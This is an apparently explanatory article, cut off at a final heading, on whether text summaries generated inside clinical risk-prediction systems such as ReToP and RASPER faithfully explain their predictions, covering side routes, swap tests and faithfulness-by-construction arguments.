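# Faithfulness of learned natural-language intermediate representations in predictive models

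## What a learned text intermediate is and what faithfulness means

A clinical prediction model takes data about a patient and returns a number, such as the probability that the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Some recent systems do this in two steps. A language model turns the patient's record into a passage of text, and a second model predicts the risk from that passage. Developers train the language model to make the prediction more accurate. Because the passage is ordinary prose, it looks like the reason for the prediction, and a hospital might want to show it to clinicians as an explanation. That would sometimes be justified, but the passage can also be false, or true but irrelevant to the prediction, and clinicians can't tell which by reading it.

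### From record to risk

The *record*, written x, is the original patient data: diagnosis codes, laboratory values, clinical notes. The *writer* is the language model that turns the record into text. The *text intermediate*, written z, is what the writer produces for the *predictor*, the model that reads the text and outputs a risk, ŷ. The true outcome is y, which equals 1 if the patient returns and 0 if not. In symbols:

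z ∼ g(· | x), ŷ = f(z)

Here g is the writer and f is the predictor. The sign ∼ means that the writer samples its text, so one record can yield different wordings on different runs. Some predictors take inputs besides the text, in which case the second expression becomes ŷ = f(z, x).

An invented patient serves as the running example. The task is to predict readmission within 30 days of discharge, and from the patient's record the writer produces this text:

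> Heart failure, ejection fraction 30%. Creatinine rose from 1.1 to 1.9 mg/dL. Discharged on furosemide. Lives alone.

The predictor gives a risk of 0.62 from this text. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and 30% is well below normal. Creatinine is a blood marker of kidney function, and a rise of that size suggests that the kidneys are working less well. Furosemide is a drug that removes excess fluid. A cardiologist would recognise every item as a reason to expect the patient to return to hospital. The example is useful because the text looks like a good explanation before anyone has checked whether it is one.

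*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) applies the same design to education. One language model reads a student's past answers and writes a summary of what the student knows, and another uses only that summary to estimate the probability that the student will answer a new question correctly. Clinical versions include *RASPER* (Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, 2026), which summarises discharge notes, and *ReToP* (Lovon-Melgarejo, Damase-Michel and colleagues, 2026), which rewrites coded records.

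### How this differs from an explanation written afterwards

Most explanatory text in clinical AI is written after the model makes its prediction. A separate method estimates how much each input contributed, and a language model turns those estimates into prose. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) tested such a system that predicted whether mild cognitive impairment would become Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Using 307 people with complete data, Kamalov hid some of their more expensive tests from the model, collected the narratives, and then restored the hidden tests to see what actually changed.

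The 51,200 narratives, written by four language models, were often wrong about the evidence behind them. When the prompt did not constrain them, the models with publicly available weights acknowledged a missing test in only 48% of cases. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised that to 88%. Statements about whether obtaining a missing test would change the prediction were still right only 27% to 41% of the time, until Kamalov added a loop that checked each claim against the predictive model. Some of the problem lay in the estimates that the narratives described. Depending on how the system filled the gaps, 12% to 23% of the estimated contribution went to tests whose results were missing, so a narrative could report the estimates accurately and still mislead.

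In that arrangement, the model computes the risk before the narrative is written, so deleting the narrative or replacing it with its opposite would not change the risk. The predictor computes the risk from a text intermediate, so changing that text can change the risk. The argument that a text-only design is faithful starts from this advantage.

A text intermediate does not make the system transparent, though. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison et al., 2021) divides explanations into post-hoc ones, applied to a finished model, and in-built ones, which belong to the model itself. The in-built category includes both models whose workings a person can follow, such as a small decision tree, and models that generate an explanatory text by opaque means while predicting. A text intermediate is at best in-built in the opaque sense. The clinician can read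 the four statements about the invented patient, but not the computation that selected them from the record or the one that turned them into 0.62.

### What "learned" adds

A text intermediate is *learned* when developers train the model that writes it, or select among that model's outputs, for predictive accuracy. *RLPF* (2024), short for reinforcement learning from prediction feedback, is a simple example. A writer model summarises a list of a user's past activities, and a language model then predicts the user's next activity from the summary. One term of the writer's reward is positive if the prediction matches what the user did and zero otherwise. A second term, with an adjustable weight, depends on the summary's length. Training makes the writer more likely to produce summaries that receive higher rewards.

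For a risk between 0 and 1, the usual measure of error is the log loss:

L = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

Training then favours writers whose texts lead to a low L. Suppose the invented patient does return to hospital. The text above led to a predicted risk of 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.48. If another text moved the predictor to 0.80, the loss would fall to about 0.22, and training would push the writer towards that text. This would happen whether or not the text was true or a clinician could follow it, and whether the predictor responded to its meaning or to a quirk of phrasing, because the loss depends only on the predicted risk and the outcome.

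Text that helps a prediction often explains it too. Accurate statements about a failing heart are useful for predicting readmission, and a writer that invents things at random will usually predict badly. Developers also train the writer to stay close to normal prose. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, for example, penalise it for straying far from how it behaved before reward-driven training. Such a penalty mostly keeps the text readable, and gives no direct reason to think that the readable content is what changed the predicted risk.

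Developers judge success by how well the system predicts outcomes, usually using AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Much of the evidence comes from two collections of hospital records available to credentialed researchers. MIMIC-III covers more than 40,000 critical-care patients admitted between 2001 and 2012. MIMIC-IV covers more than 380,000 patients admitted to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. A high AUROC on either is evidence that the whole system ranks patients well, but two systems could have the same AUROC even if only one produced faithful text.

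### Where the idea came from

The ancestor of the design did not write anything; it deleted. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained one component to mark each word of a document as kept or dropped, and another to predict from the kept words alone. They called the kept words a rationale, and nobody told the system which words to keep. Both components minimised a single cost:

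cost = (prediction error)² + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of switches between keeping and dropping)

The λ₁ term makes rationales short, and the λ₂ term favors phrases over scattered words. The system was tested on beer reviews, where the task was to predict ratings for aspects such as appearance and smell. Of the words it selected for appearance, 96% came from sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention-based model. Because every word comes from the input, such a rationale cannot contain an invented fact, although it could still mislead by omitting a "not".

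Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, moved to freely composed language. Each of their strings describes a task rather than a single case. In one experiment, the system was given four images that shared some property, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and had to decide whether a fifth image shared it. One model generated candidate descriptions of the property. A second model, which had learned to match images with descriptions, scored each candidate. The system kept the description with the lowest prediction loss and used it to classify the new image. The search learns by selecting a string, without changing either model.

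Accuracy was 70%, against 64% for the best alternative that did not use language in this way and 78% when the experimenters supplied the true description. The chosen descriptions rarely matched the true ones. In some cases several descriptions fitted the images equally well. In others a partial description was enough, because knowing that the property involved a circle ruled out the wrong answers. This early work therefore already showed that a description can be useful without being correct, in a simple setting of coloured shapes where correctness was easy to check.

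The more direct forerunner in medicine, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), uses fixed concepts instead of sentences. Its networks have the form f(g(x)), where g estimates human-named concepts from the input and f predicts from those estimates alone. For knee x-rays, the networks predicted the severity of arthritis from ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task; the typical error was 0.418 on the severity scale, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that value and see how the prediction changes.

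Text intermediates are appealing largely because they seem to offer the same thing in sentences. But Koh and colleagues had a radiologist's label for every concept in every training image, and they trained the network to match those labels. Problems appeared even with such labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input images, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites three papers on "information leakage", the passage of unintended information through the bottleneck. These problems are probably no milder in free text, which has no fixed list of concepts, usually has no label for what each phrase should mean to the predictor, and can carry far more information than ten numbers.

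### Faithful, plausible, grounded

*Faithfulness* is how accurately the text represents what produced the prediction. *Plausibility* is how convincing the text is to a human reader, regardless of what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers routinely confused the two and that confusing them is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model reached it, and would be better off with no explanation.

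*Grounding* is whether the patient's record supports the statements in the text, whereas faithfulness concerns the relation between the text and the prediction. Some papers use one word for both. Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues, for instance, call a rewrite faithful when the original record entails it, which is grounding as defined here.

The invented patient shows that a text can have one of the three properties without the others. Suppose that the risk of 0.62 came from a count of earlier admissions, which reached the predictor as a separate input, and that the writer produced "missed several dialysis sessions". That text is only plausible, because a clinician would readily accept it as a reason for readmission, but the record contains no dialysis and the predictor gave the phrase no weight. If the writer had instead produced "blood group A, ate meals on the ward", every word might match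 the record, but the text would be only grounded, because it would neither explain the risk to a clinician nor account for the predictor's computation.

A text can be faithful without being believable or true. Suppose the predictor now receives only the text, which reads "prefers a bed by the window", although the record mentions no such preference. The predictor has learned a chance association in its training data and raises its risk estimate for patients with that preference. The text is faithful because it correctly shows what the predictor used, even though it is false and no clinician would believe it.

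Asking doctors whether a text makes sense therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with human-provided answers, and by that rule the 96% that Lei and colleagues reported measures agreement with annotators, not faithfulness. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works.

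Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify, with the same tests that apply to explanations written afterwards. They point to attention weights, numbers inside a network that many researchers had read as a built-in record of which words mattered, until later work cast doubt on that reading. By the same reasoning, a text intermediate needs to be tested for faithfulness even though it is part of the mechanism.

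They propose measuring the degree of faithfulness for particular tasks and kinds of input, rather than demanding perfection. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails, and calling it "unfaithful" for that reason is not very informative. A text might account well for the risks of patients with heart failure and badly for those of patients admitted after surgery, and a hospital could act on that difference.

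### What an assessor has to find out

Someone who must decide whether the text beside the 0.62 explains it has four questions to answer:

- Does anything bypass the text? If diagnosis codes or past admissions also reach the predictor directly, the four statements may have contributed little to the risk, however good they are.
- Is the text true? The record should show a creatinine of 1.1 and then 1.9, and a patient who lives alone.
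- Does the predictor use what the text states? If "ejection fraction 30%" became "ejection fraction 60%" and the risk stayed at 0.62, the most alarming statement on the page would have played no part.
- Do the choice of facts and the wording carry something unstated? Suppose that the writer mentions living alone only for patients whose records already point to readmission, and leaves it out for others who live alone too. The phrase would then pass the writer's own forecast to the predictor, while a clinician would read it as a remark about the patient's home.

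## Tracing every route from the record to the prediction

A *side route* is any path by which the record reaches the prediction without passing through the text. An assessor can often largely determine whether a system has one from its equations or code, without reading any summaries.

The developers of the clinical systems ReToP and RASPER deliberately included side routes in both. Any summary leaves things out, and predictions often improve if the predictor can recover what is missing. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give an example with pictures of clothes in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. The category "tops" doesn't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover, so they add a side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers computed from the picture, to supply the rest. The same reasoning applies to a patient whose four-line summary omits a relevant laboratory value.

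### How ReToP trains its writer

ReToP, from January 2026, starts by printing the patient's coded record as a long list of items and values. No correct rewrites of these lists exist for the writer to learn from, so Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues make eight versions of each record. One keeps the most recent entries, and another keeps the abnormal values. Three use standard statistical methods to keep the items most closely related to the outcome, two choose items at random, and the last copies the whole record. A classifier trained on patient outcomes scores all of these versions, and the best-scoring quarter become *pseudo-labels*, the examples that teach the writer to rewrite. From the start of the writer's training, then, outcomes influence what it keeps.

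The predictor is a language model with 149 million parameters, while the writer has 7 or 8 billion. The predictor trains on both original records and rewrites, with the patient's real outcome as the correct answer in both cases.

The next step fits the writer to the predictor. For each patient, the writer produces eight candidate rewrites, and the predictor estimates the risk from each one. The *Classifier Supervised Contribution* score, or CSC, then compares the candidates:

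CSC(zⱼ) = exp(p(y | zⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(p(y | zₖ) / τ)

Here p(y | zⱼ) is the probability the predictor assigns to the true outcome given rewrite zⱼ, and the sum runs over all candidates. The scores add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how much of that total goes to the best candidate.

Suppose the example patient, who did return to hospital, has only three candidates, which lead to risks of 0.62, 0.80 and 0.50. With τ = 0.1, their scores are about 0.14, 0.82 and 0.04. With τ = 0.3, they are 0.29, 0.52 and 0.19. The second candidate would earn the same score if an invented fact had led to its risk of 0.80.

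The writer also has its own probability of producing each candidate. Training brings these probabilities closer to the CSC scores by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The total loss is:

L = λ · L(language) + (1 − λ) · L(KL)

L(language) is the ordinary loss for predicting text word by word, and λ sets the balance. Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 0.75. At 0, only the predictor's scores guide the writer. Many systems, including RASPER, use a KL penalty to keep the writer close to its earlier behaviour, but the KL loss in ReToP pulls the writer towards whatever helps the predictor.

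Finally, Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues retrain the predictor on up to 4,000 rewrites from the trained writer, a step they call inoculation. The writer has already adapted to the predictor, so after this step each is adapted to the other.

This training seems to matter a good deal for predicting mortality. With a writer that started from the Qwen language model, the full procedure gave an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.649 without the KL alignment and 0.588 when an off-the-shelf model wrote the text.

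### What reaches the output in ReToP

When ReToP makes a prediction, the same predictor reads the rewrite and the original record separately, and produces a risk from each. The system then blends them:

p = α · p(text) + (1 − α) · p(record)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The record therefore has two routes to the output:

- record → writer → text → predictor → p(text), with weight α
- record → predictor → p(record), with weight 1 − α

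The second route is a side route. The full formula also averages over several rewrites of the same record, giving more weight to those the writer was more likely to produce. If a hospital uses that average but displays only one rewrite, clinicians see only one of the rewrites that contributed to the prediction.

Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues tested ReToP on three tasks in MIMIC-IV. The table compares ModernBERT, the same kind of predictor as ReToP's but trained on records that were not rewritten, with the version of ReToP whose writer started from the Llama language model. The last column gives the α that worked best.

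| Task | ModernBERT, AUROC | ReToP, AUROC | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death during the next hospital visit | 0.580 | 0.719 | 1 |
| Readmission within 15 days | 0.710 | 0.721 | 0 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0 |

Only the mortality gain is large, and it is very uncertain. The dataset for that task has 585 deaths among 29,091 cases, so a random tenth set aside for testing would contain about 58. The reported spread is ±0.036. Another baseline, BioMedBERT, also beat ModernBERT on mortality, with an AUROC of 0.642, and the gain is roughly half as large when measured against it. The gain for length of stay, 0.002, is smaller than its spread of 0.006.

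Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues also tested the system on eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from many American hospitals, keeping the writer unchanged and training only the predictor. The mortality AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.813 for ModernBERT. The eICU task is much easier for both models, but the result gives little reason to expect the large gain to carry over to other datasets.

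For anyone who wants to use the text as an explanation, the last column matters more than the AUROCs. Mortality prediction did best from the rewrites alone, while readmission and length-of-stay prediction did best at α = 0, where the system uses no rewrite when it makes a prediction. If a hospital displayed a rewrite beside a readmission risk computed at α = 0, that text would have played no part in the calculation.

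The rewrites may still have helped at α = 0, because the predictor trained on them and may have learned from the extra examples. But that effect on training doesn't explain why the model made this prediction for this patient.

The pattern also depended on record length. For readmission and length of stay, rewrites made little difference with short records and reduced accuracy with longer ones, which Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues attribute to worse rewriting. For mortality, rewrites gave better results at every length. They suggest that rewriting removes noise from sparse mortality data, while the other two tasks need full clinical detail.

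So whether ReToP predicts from its text depends on α. Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues open their paper by asking for the "clinical rationales" behind a prediction, but the rewrite could be one only where α is above zero. Their review of 15 patients' rewrites, which covered only mortality, assessed whether the text was true and clinically useful, not how much it contributed to the risk. An assessor should ask for the value of α for each task in the version that the hospital will run.

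### How RASPER rewards a summary

RASPER, from October 2026, trains its writer by reinforcement learning from prediction feedback. This can be unstable if the writer has not already been trained on the task, so Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues start with supervised training. GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial language model, summarises each discharge note, and the writer learns to imitate those summaries. Meanwhile, the predictor trains for 20 passes through the data so that its feedback will be informative.

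Then the reward-driven stage begins. The writer summarises the notes from each of a patient's visits, the system joins the summaries with the most recent first, and the predictor estimates the outcome. The reward is a reference loss minus the current prediction loss:

r = ℓ(reference) − ℓ(current)

The reference is the average of the five lowest losses recorded for the same patient during the predictor's warm-up. Suppose the invented patient's five lowest losses were 0.36, 0.38, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.44, which average 0.40. If the new summary leads to a loss of 0.25, the reward is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. For a patient who returned, a loss of 0.40 corresponds to a predicted risk of about 0.67, and a loss of 0.25 to about 0.78.

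The system next compares this reward with the rewards for other patients in the training batch by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the reward of 0.15 becomes 1.0. If the mean is instead 0.20, the same summary gets −0.5, and training makes it less likely even though the prediction improved. The system limits these values to between −2 and 2. The algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the writer in steps of limited size.

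Like any reward based only on prediction loss, the 0.15 does not measure whether the summary is true or whether a clinician could follow it. Every word in every summary of a patient's visits receives the same reward, so "lives alone" gets credit for an improvement that may have come entirely from the creatinine result. The reward also does not isolate what the text contributed, because the loss depends on everything the predictor received.

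RASPER adds a KL penalty (weight 0.02) and a bonus for variety in the writer's choices (weight 0.01) to the PPO loss, not to the reward. Neither term depends on whether the record supports what the text states.

The original method had the isolation of the text that is missing here. Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced reinforcement learning from prediction feedback in *RLPF*. Their predictor was a frozen language model, one that training never changed, and it read only the summary. It had to pick the user's next film, book or place from four options. Predictions from trained summaries were about 13% better than those from untrained summaries. They were also 12% better than predictions from the user's full activity history, though the summaries were roughly a quarter as long. Because the predictor was frozen and had no other information about the user, a consistent rise in reward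 had to come from the summaries.

RASPER drops both conditions. Its predictor receives coded data as well as text and keeps training alongside the writer. The loss on a patient can therefore fall because the summary improved, because the predictor made better use of the codes, or because the predictor had simply trained for longer. Subtracting the batch mean cancels any improvement that all patients share, but not an improvement specific to how the predictor handles the codes of patients with heart failure, which would still increase the writer's reward.

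### The part of RASPER that nobody can read

The coded data reach RASPER's predictor as *soft prompts*, continuous vectors that occupy the positions where a language model would normally receive words. RETAIN, a neural network designed for sequences of hospital visits, condenses the patient's diagnosis, medication and procedure codes. Another layer turns the result into eight vectors of 2,304 numbers each. They go in front of the summary, and the predictor processes the two together:

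- discharge notes → writer → text → predictor → risk
- diagnosis, medication and procedure codes → RETAIN → eight vectors → predictor → risk

A clinician can read the text. Nobody can read the 18,432 numbers.

The paper's abstract describes the soft prompts as a way to ground the summariser in the patient's clinical context. But in the equations, the summariser receives only the discharge note, and the soft prompts enter at the predictor. The codes influence the summariser only through the reward, so a fact recorded only in the codes can't properly appear in the text, however much it affects the risk. This mismatch is a good reason to trace routes from the equations or the code rather than from a paper's abstract.

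Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues want the writer to keep evidence that complements the codes instead of repeating them. That makes sense for prediction, but it could make the text worse as an explanation. Suppose the invented patient's heart failure is already in the diagnosis codes. Mentioning it again may not lower the loss at all, and a summary has limited space, so a successful writer might drop "heart failure, ejection fraction 30%" and keep "lives alone", which no code records. The clinician would then see a risk of 0.62 beside a text that omits its main cause. The paper doesn't test whether this happens, but the stated aim gives reason to expect it.

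The ablations, in which Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time, show how much the second route is worth. These are the results for readmission in MIMIC-IV, averaged over four runs:

| Version | What the predictor received | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Reward-trained summaries and coded-data vectors | 0.725 |
| Untuned GPT summaries | GPT-5.4 mini summaries and coded-data vectors | 0.708 |
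| Supervised start only | Summaries without reward training, and coded-data vectors | 0.701 |
| No summarisation | Raw notes and coded-data vectors | 0.691 |
| No coded-data encoder | Reward-trained summaries alone | 0.685 |

Reward training improved the AUROC by 0.024 over the supervised starting point and by 0.017 over the GPT summaries. Removing the coded data lowered it by 0.040, a larger effect than any other change. The ranking was the same in MIMIC-III, where the full system reached 0.704 and the version without coded data reached 0.661.

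The table can't establish that RASPER relies more on codes than on text, because no version removes the notes altogether. The version without summarisation still reads them in raw form. The nearest comparison is RETAIN, a separate model that uses only codes, which reached 0.673. Codes alone and text alone therefore perform about equally well, and the combination outperforms both. This would be expected if the two sources contained much of the same information, and it doesn't show which of them produced any particular patient's predicted risk.

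### Swapping one input at a time

A more direct approach, the *swap test*, is to change one input to the trained system while holding the others fixed, and measure how much the predicted risk changes. It needs no retraining, only the ability to give the predictor a chosen text and a chosen record.

The assessor begins by listing everything that the predictor receives. Some inputs are easy to overlook, such as age and sex, the number of earlier visits, or a risk score from another model. Then there are two swaps to make, using data from a second patient, the donor:

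1. Hold the text fixed and swap the record. The predictor receives the patient's own text with the donor's codes and other direct inputs. Any change in risk came through a side route.
2. Hold the record fixed and swap the text. The predictor receives the donor's text with the patient's own direct inputs. Any change in risk came through the text.

In the first swap, the assessor must save the original text and reuse it. If the writer runs again on the donor's record, the text changes too, and the swap no longer separates the routes.

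The arithmetic is simplest in a blend like ReToP's. Suppose that the invented patient's text leads to a risk of 0.62, as before, that the record read directly leads to 0.30, and that α = 0.25. The output is:

p = 0.25 × 0.62 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.155 + 0.225 = 0.38

Suppose also that the donor's text leads to 0.22 and the donor's record to 0.70, so that each differs from the patient's value by 0.40. Swapping the record raises the output from 0.38 to 0.68, a change of 0.30. Swapping the text lowers it from 0.38 to 0.28, a change of 0.10. The side route has three times the effect of the text because their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

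The same weights apply to smaller edits. If changing "ejection fraction 30%" to "ejection fraction 60%" lowers the text risk by 0.20, from 0.62 to 0.42, the output falls by only 0.05, to 0.33. The predictor responds strongly to ejection fraction, but the weighting then reduces that response by three quarters, so a clinician who saw only the output might think the predictor barely responds. An assessor should therefore look at both the text risk and the final risk wherever the system computes them separately.

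With the patient's record risk fixed at 0.30, the output must fall between 0.225 and 0.475, whatever the text. If the hospital arranges a follow-up visit for patients whose risk exceeds 0.5, no text from the writer could have put this patient on the list.

RASPER has no α to look up, because its predictor processes the vectors and the words together. The effect of the text can then depend on the codes beside it, so it is worth running all four combinations. The figures here are invented:

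| | Patient's own codes | Donor's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's own text | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Donor's text | 0.58 | 0.12 |

Swapping the text changes the risk by 0.04 when the model has the patient's own codes and by 0.18 when it has the donor's codes. These two differences would be equal in a blend with a fixed α. They may differ here because the patient's own codes already contain most of what the text adds. The 0.04 figure applies to the risk the clinician saw, because that prediction used the patient's own codes.

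A small effect doesn't prove that the text misdescribes the prediction. If the codes and the text both mention heart failure, the predictor may have responded to it through the codes, and the text would still give the right reason. But in that case the text is like an explanation written afterwards. It loses the advantage of being part of the mechanism, so someone has to show by other means that it is correct.

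The assessor should use many donors, because a single one can mislead. A donor who resembles the patient will produce small changes whatever the predictor depends on. A very different donor can create an input unlike anything the predictor saw in training, such as a summary about a premature birth combined with the codes of an 80-year-old man, and the predictor's response may be a poor guide to its behaviour in normal use. A reasonable compromise is to choose donors of similar age and with a similar main diagnosis, but with different outcomes. It also helps to have the writer summarise the patient's own record several times. If those rewordings alone move the risk by 0.03, a text swap that moves it by 0.04 is weak evidence that the predictor depends on the summary's content.

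### Turning the comparison into a score

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, developed a test close to the first swap for image models that predict from named concepts and a side channel. They run each model once with the side channel working normally and once with its contents replaced by a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as the average of its contents over the training data. Their *Sidechannel Independence Score* is the proportion of cases in which both runs give the same final classification.

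An assessor could apply the score to clinical text with few changes. They would replace RASPER's eight vectors with those of randomly chosen patients, average the resulting risks, and count how often the patient stayed on the same side of the hospital's threshold. Because the score only counts crossings, a fall in risk from 0.95 to 0.55 would count as full agreement if the threshold were 0.5. The assessor should therefore also report the size of the changes.

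Debot and Marra use a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to say how precise such a score is:

P(|estimated score − true score| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of cases. They state that a score of 60% on 1,000 cases has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality gives a margin of about 4 percentage points at that size. A margin of 2 points would require about 4,600 cases.

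Their experiments used images of celebrities and handwritten digits, so the size of the effects may not carry over to hospital records, but the main finding probably does. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, and some did so even when the concepts contained everything the task required. Training for accuracy doesn't favor the readable route, and neither does the log loss used to train RASPER. So even if the text is complete, a developer can't conclude that the side channel is minor.

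Debot and Marra also explain why one swap is not enough. A model can respond strongly to corrections of its concepts and still rely heavily on the side channel. Similarly, if editing the text visibly changes the predicted risk, the text matters, but it may not account for most of that risk.

### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter for one patient

Papers on these systems usually report ablations like those in the RASPER table. Each ablation compares two systems across a whole test set, so it doesn't measure how much one patient's prediction depends on the text. A fall from 0.725 to 0.685 may suggest that the codes matter somewhat and the text matters a lot, but a patient's prediction can depend on the text much more or much less than that.

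One reason is that AUROC depends only on the order of the risks. Take four patients, two of whom returned to hospital:

| Patient | Returned? | Risk with the text | Risk without the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| B | Yes | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| C | No | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| D | No | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With or without the text, the model ranks every returning patient above every patient who stayed at home, so its AUROC is 1 in both cases. An ablation that compared AUROC would therefore show no difference. But removing the text lowers patient A's predicted risk by 0.18 and raises patient B's by 0.15, enough to move each across a threshold of 0.5.

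Averages can also hide the opposite pattern. If the text is decisive for a tenth of patients and irrelevant to the rest, removing it may lower accuracy noticeably. The developers will then report that the text contributes to prediction, even though the text on the screen contributed nothing for nine patients in ten.

The other reason is that an ablation normally involves training a new model without the component, and the new model learns to use whatever is left. Because notes and codes overlap, a model trained without codes can extract from the summary some information that the full system took from the vectors. Developers can use its performance to judge whether the encoder is worth having, but the clinician's question is about the model that the hospital has installed. The swap test leaves that model unchanged and gives a separate result for each patient.

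Hospitals should therefore ask for the distribution of swap effects, including the proportion of patients for whom replacing the text changes the predicted risk by more than rewording it ordinarily does, and the proportion for whom it moves the risk across the threshold for action. These figures should be broken down by task and type of patient, since the ReToP results show that some predictions can depend entirely on the text and others not at all.

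### What it costs to shrink a side route

If the side channel dominates, developers can train the system to depend on it less. Debot and Marra add a penalty that grows with the difference between the default and bottleneck modes. In one comparison on the celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict whether a person looked young, accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it, and the most influential inputs shifted from unlabelled numbers to concepts such as grey hair. The trade-off was worse on the digit task, where no model limited to simple combinations of concepts was both accurate and independent of the side channel. The concepts were sufficient for that task, but these models needed the side channel to combine them.

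Kalampalikis and colleagues also limit the side channel during training, so that predictions rest mainly on the concepts. When Debot and Marra tried a dropout method from that work, it reduced dependence on the side channel only as far as it could without hurting accuracy. That may suit a developer who prioritizes accuracy, but a hospital that intends to show the text as an explanation may reasonably want to reduce the dependence further, even if accuracy falls.

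The more drastic remedy is to remove the side route and predict from the text alone. The version of RASPER without the coded-data encoder gives a rough estimate of the loss in performance, with AUROC for readmission falling by 0.040 in MIMIC-IV and 0.043 in MIMIC-III. At 0.685, the MIMIC-IV version still did slightly better than RETAIN using codes alone. For mortality, the ReToP results suggest that predicting from text alone may not reduce performance at all, but the test data include so few deaths that this needs confirming on other data.

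## Deciding what a text-only route can prove

Suppose the hospital removes the coded-data vectors and anything else that bypasses the text, so that the predictor receives only the four-line summary. The system then has the form ŷ = f(z). Anything in the record that affected the predicted risk must have done so through the summary, which an explanation written afterwards can't guarantee. Supporters call such a system *faithful by construction*. The phrase is accurate about the predictor's input, but clinicians could easily think it covers the whole path from record to predicted risk.

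### The guarantee

If a deterministic predictor sees only the text, two patients with identical texts must receive the same predicted risk, even if one has had nine earlier admissions and the other none. An assessor can use this as a quick check on a supposedly text-only system, because different risks for identical texts mean that the predictor is receiving other information.

Information theory gives a more general version, the *data-processing inequality*:

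I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z)

X, Z and Ŷ stand for the record, the text and the risk across all patients. The *mutual information* I measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that the risk can't carry more information about the record than the text does. If a writer could produce only four different texts, for example, the text would carry at most two bits about the record, and the predictor could return at most four different risks. Even a more powerful predictor can't recover information that isn't in the text.

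*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning in a system called FRESH. Like the rationale models of Lei and colleagues, FRESH predicts from words extracted from a document, but its parts are trained separately. The first model learns to classify whole documents, and its attention weights or gradients are used to score each word's importance. A simple rule then keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken passage. A new classifier is trained on these extracts. The scores may be a poor guide to how the first model works, but the new classifier receives only the extract when it makes a prediction.

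The loss of accuracy was often small. Jain and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. The best version of FRESH scored 0.94 when given 30% of each film review, compared with 0.95 for a model given the full text. When given 10% of each abstract in a set of clinical trial reports, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.73 for the full-text model. The largest loss was on single sentences from film reviews, where the score fell from 0.90 to 0.81.

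### What the guarantee leaves open

The inequality only sets an upper limit. A predictor that returned 0.12 for every patient would satisfy it, and so would one that used only the number of words in the text. The clinician would still see the predictor's complete input, but what the text says about heart failure would not affect the prediction.

Even if the predictor responds to the words, it may not use them as a clinician would. A cardiologist sees "discharged on furosemide" as a sign that the patient had been retaining fluid. The predictor might instead lower its risk estimate, having learned that patients whose summaries mention a discharge drug tend to have had well-planned discharges. Training can also move the meaning a phrase has for the predictor further from its ordinary meaning, which is called language drift.

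The text doesn't show why the writer chose these facts, either. One experiment in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* rewarded the writer for including the word "misconception" in its summaries of students. Within a few training steps, the share of summaries containing the word rose from under 80% to over 95%. For some students, the writer included the word because of the reward, though a teacher reading the summary would naturally assume that something in the student's answers had prompted it.

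Jain and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that their method doesn't readily show why it selected a particular extract, and that they don't clearly understand how the classifier uses it. Their guarantee covers which part of the document reached the classifier.

### When the writer has already decided

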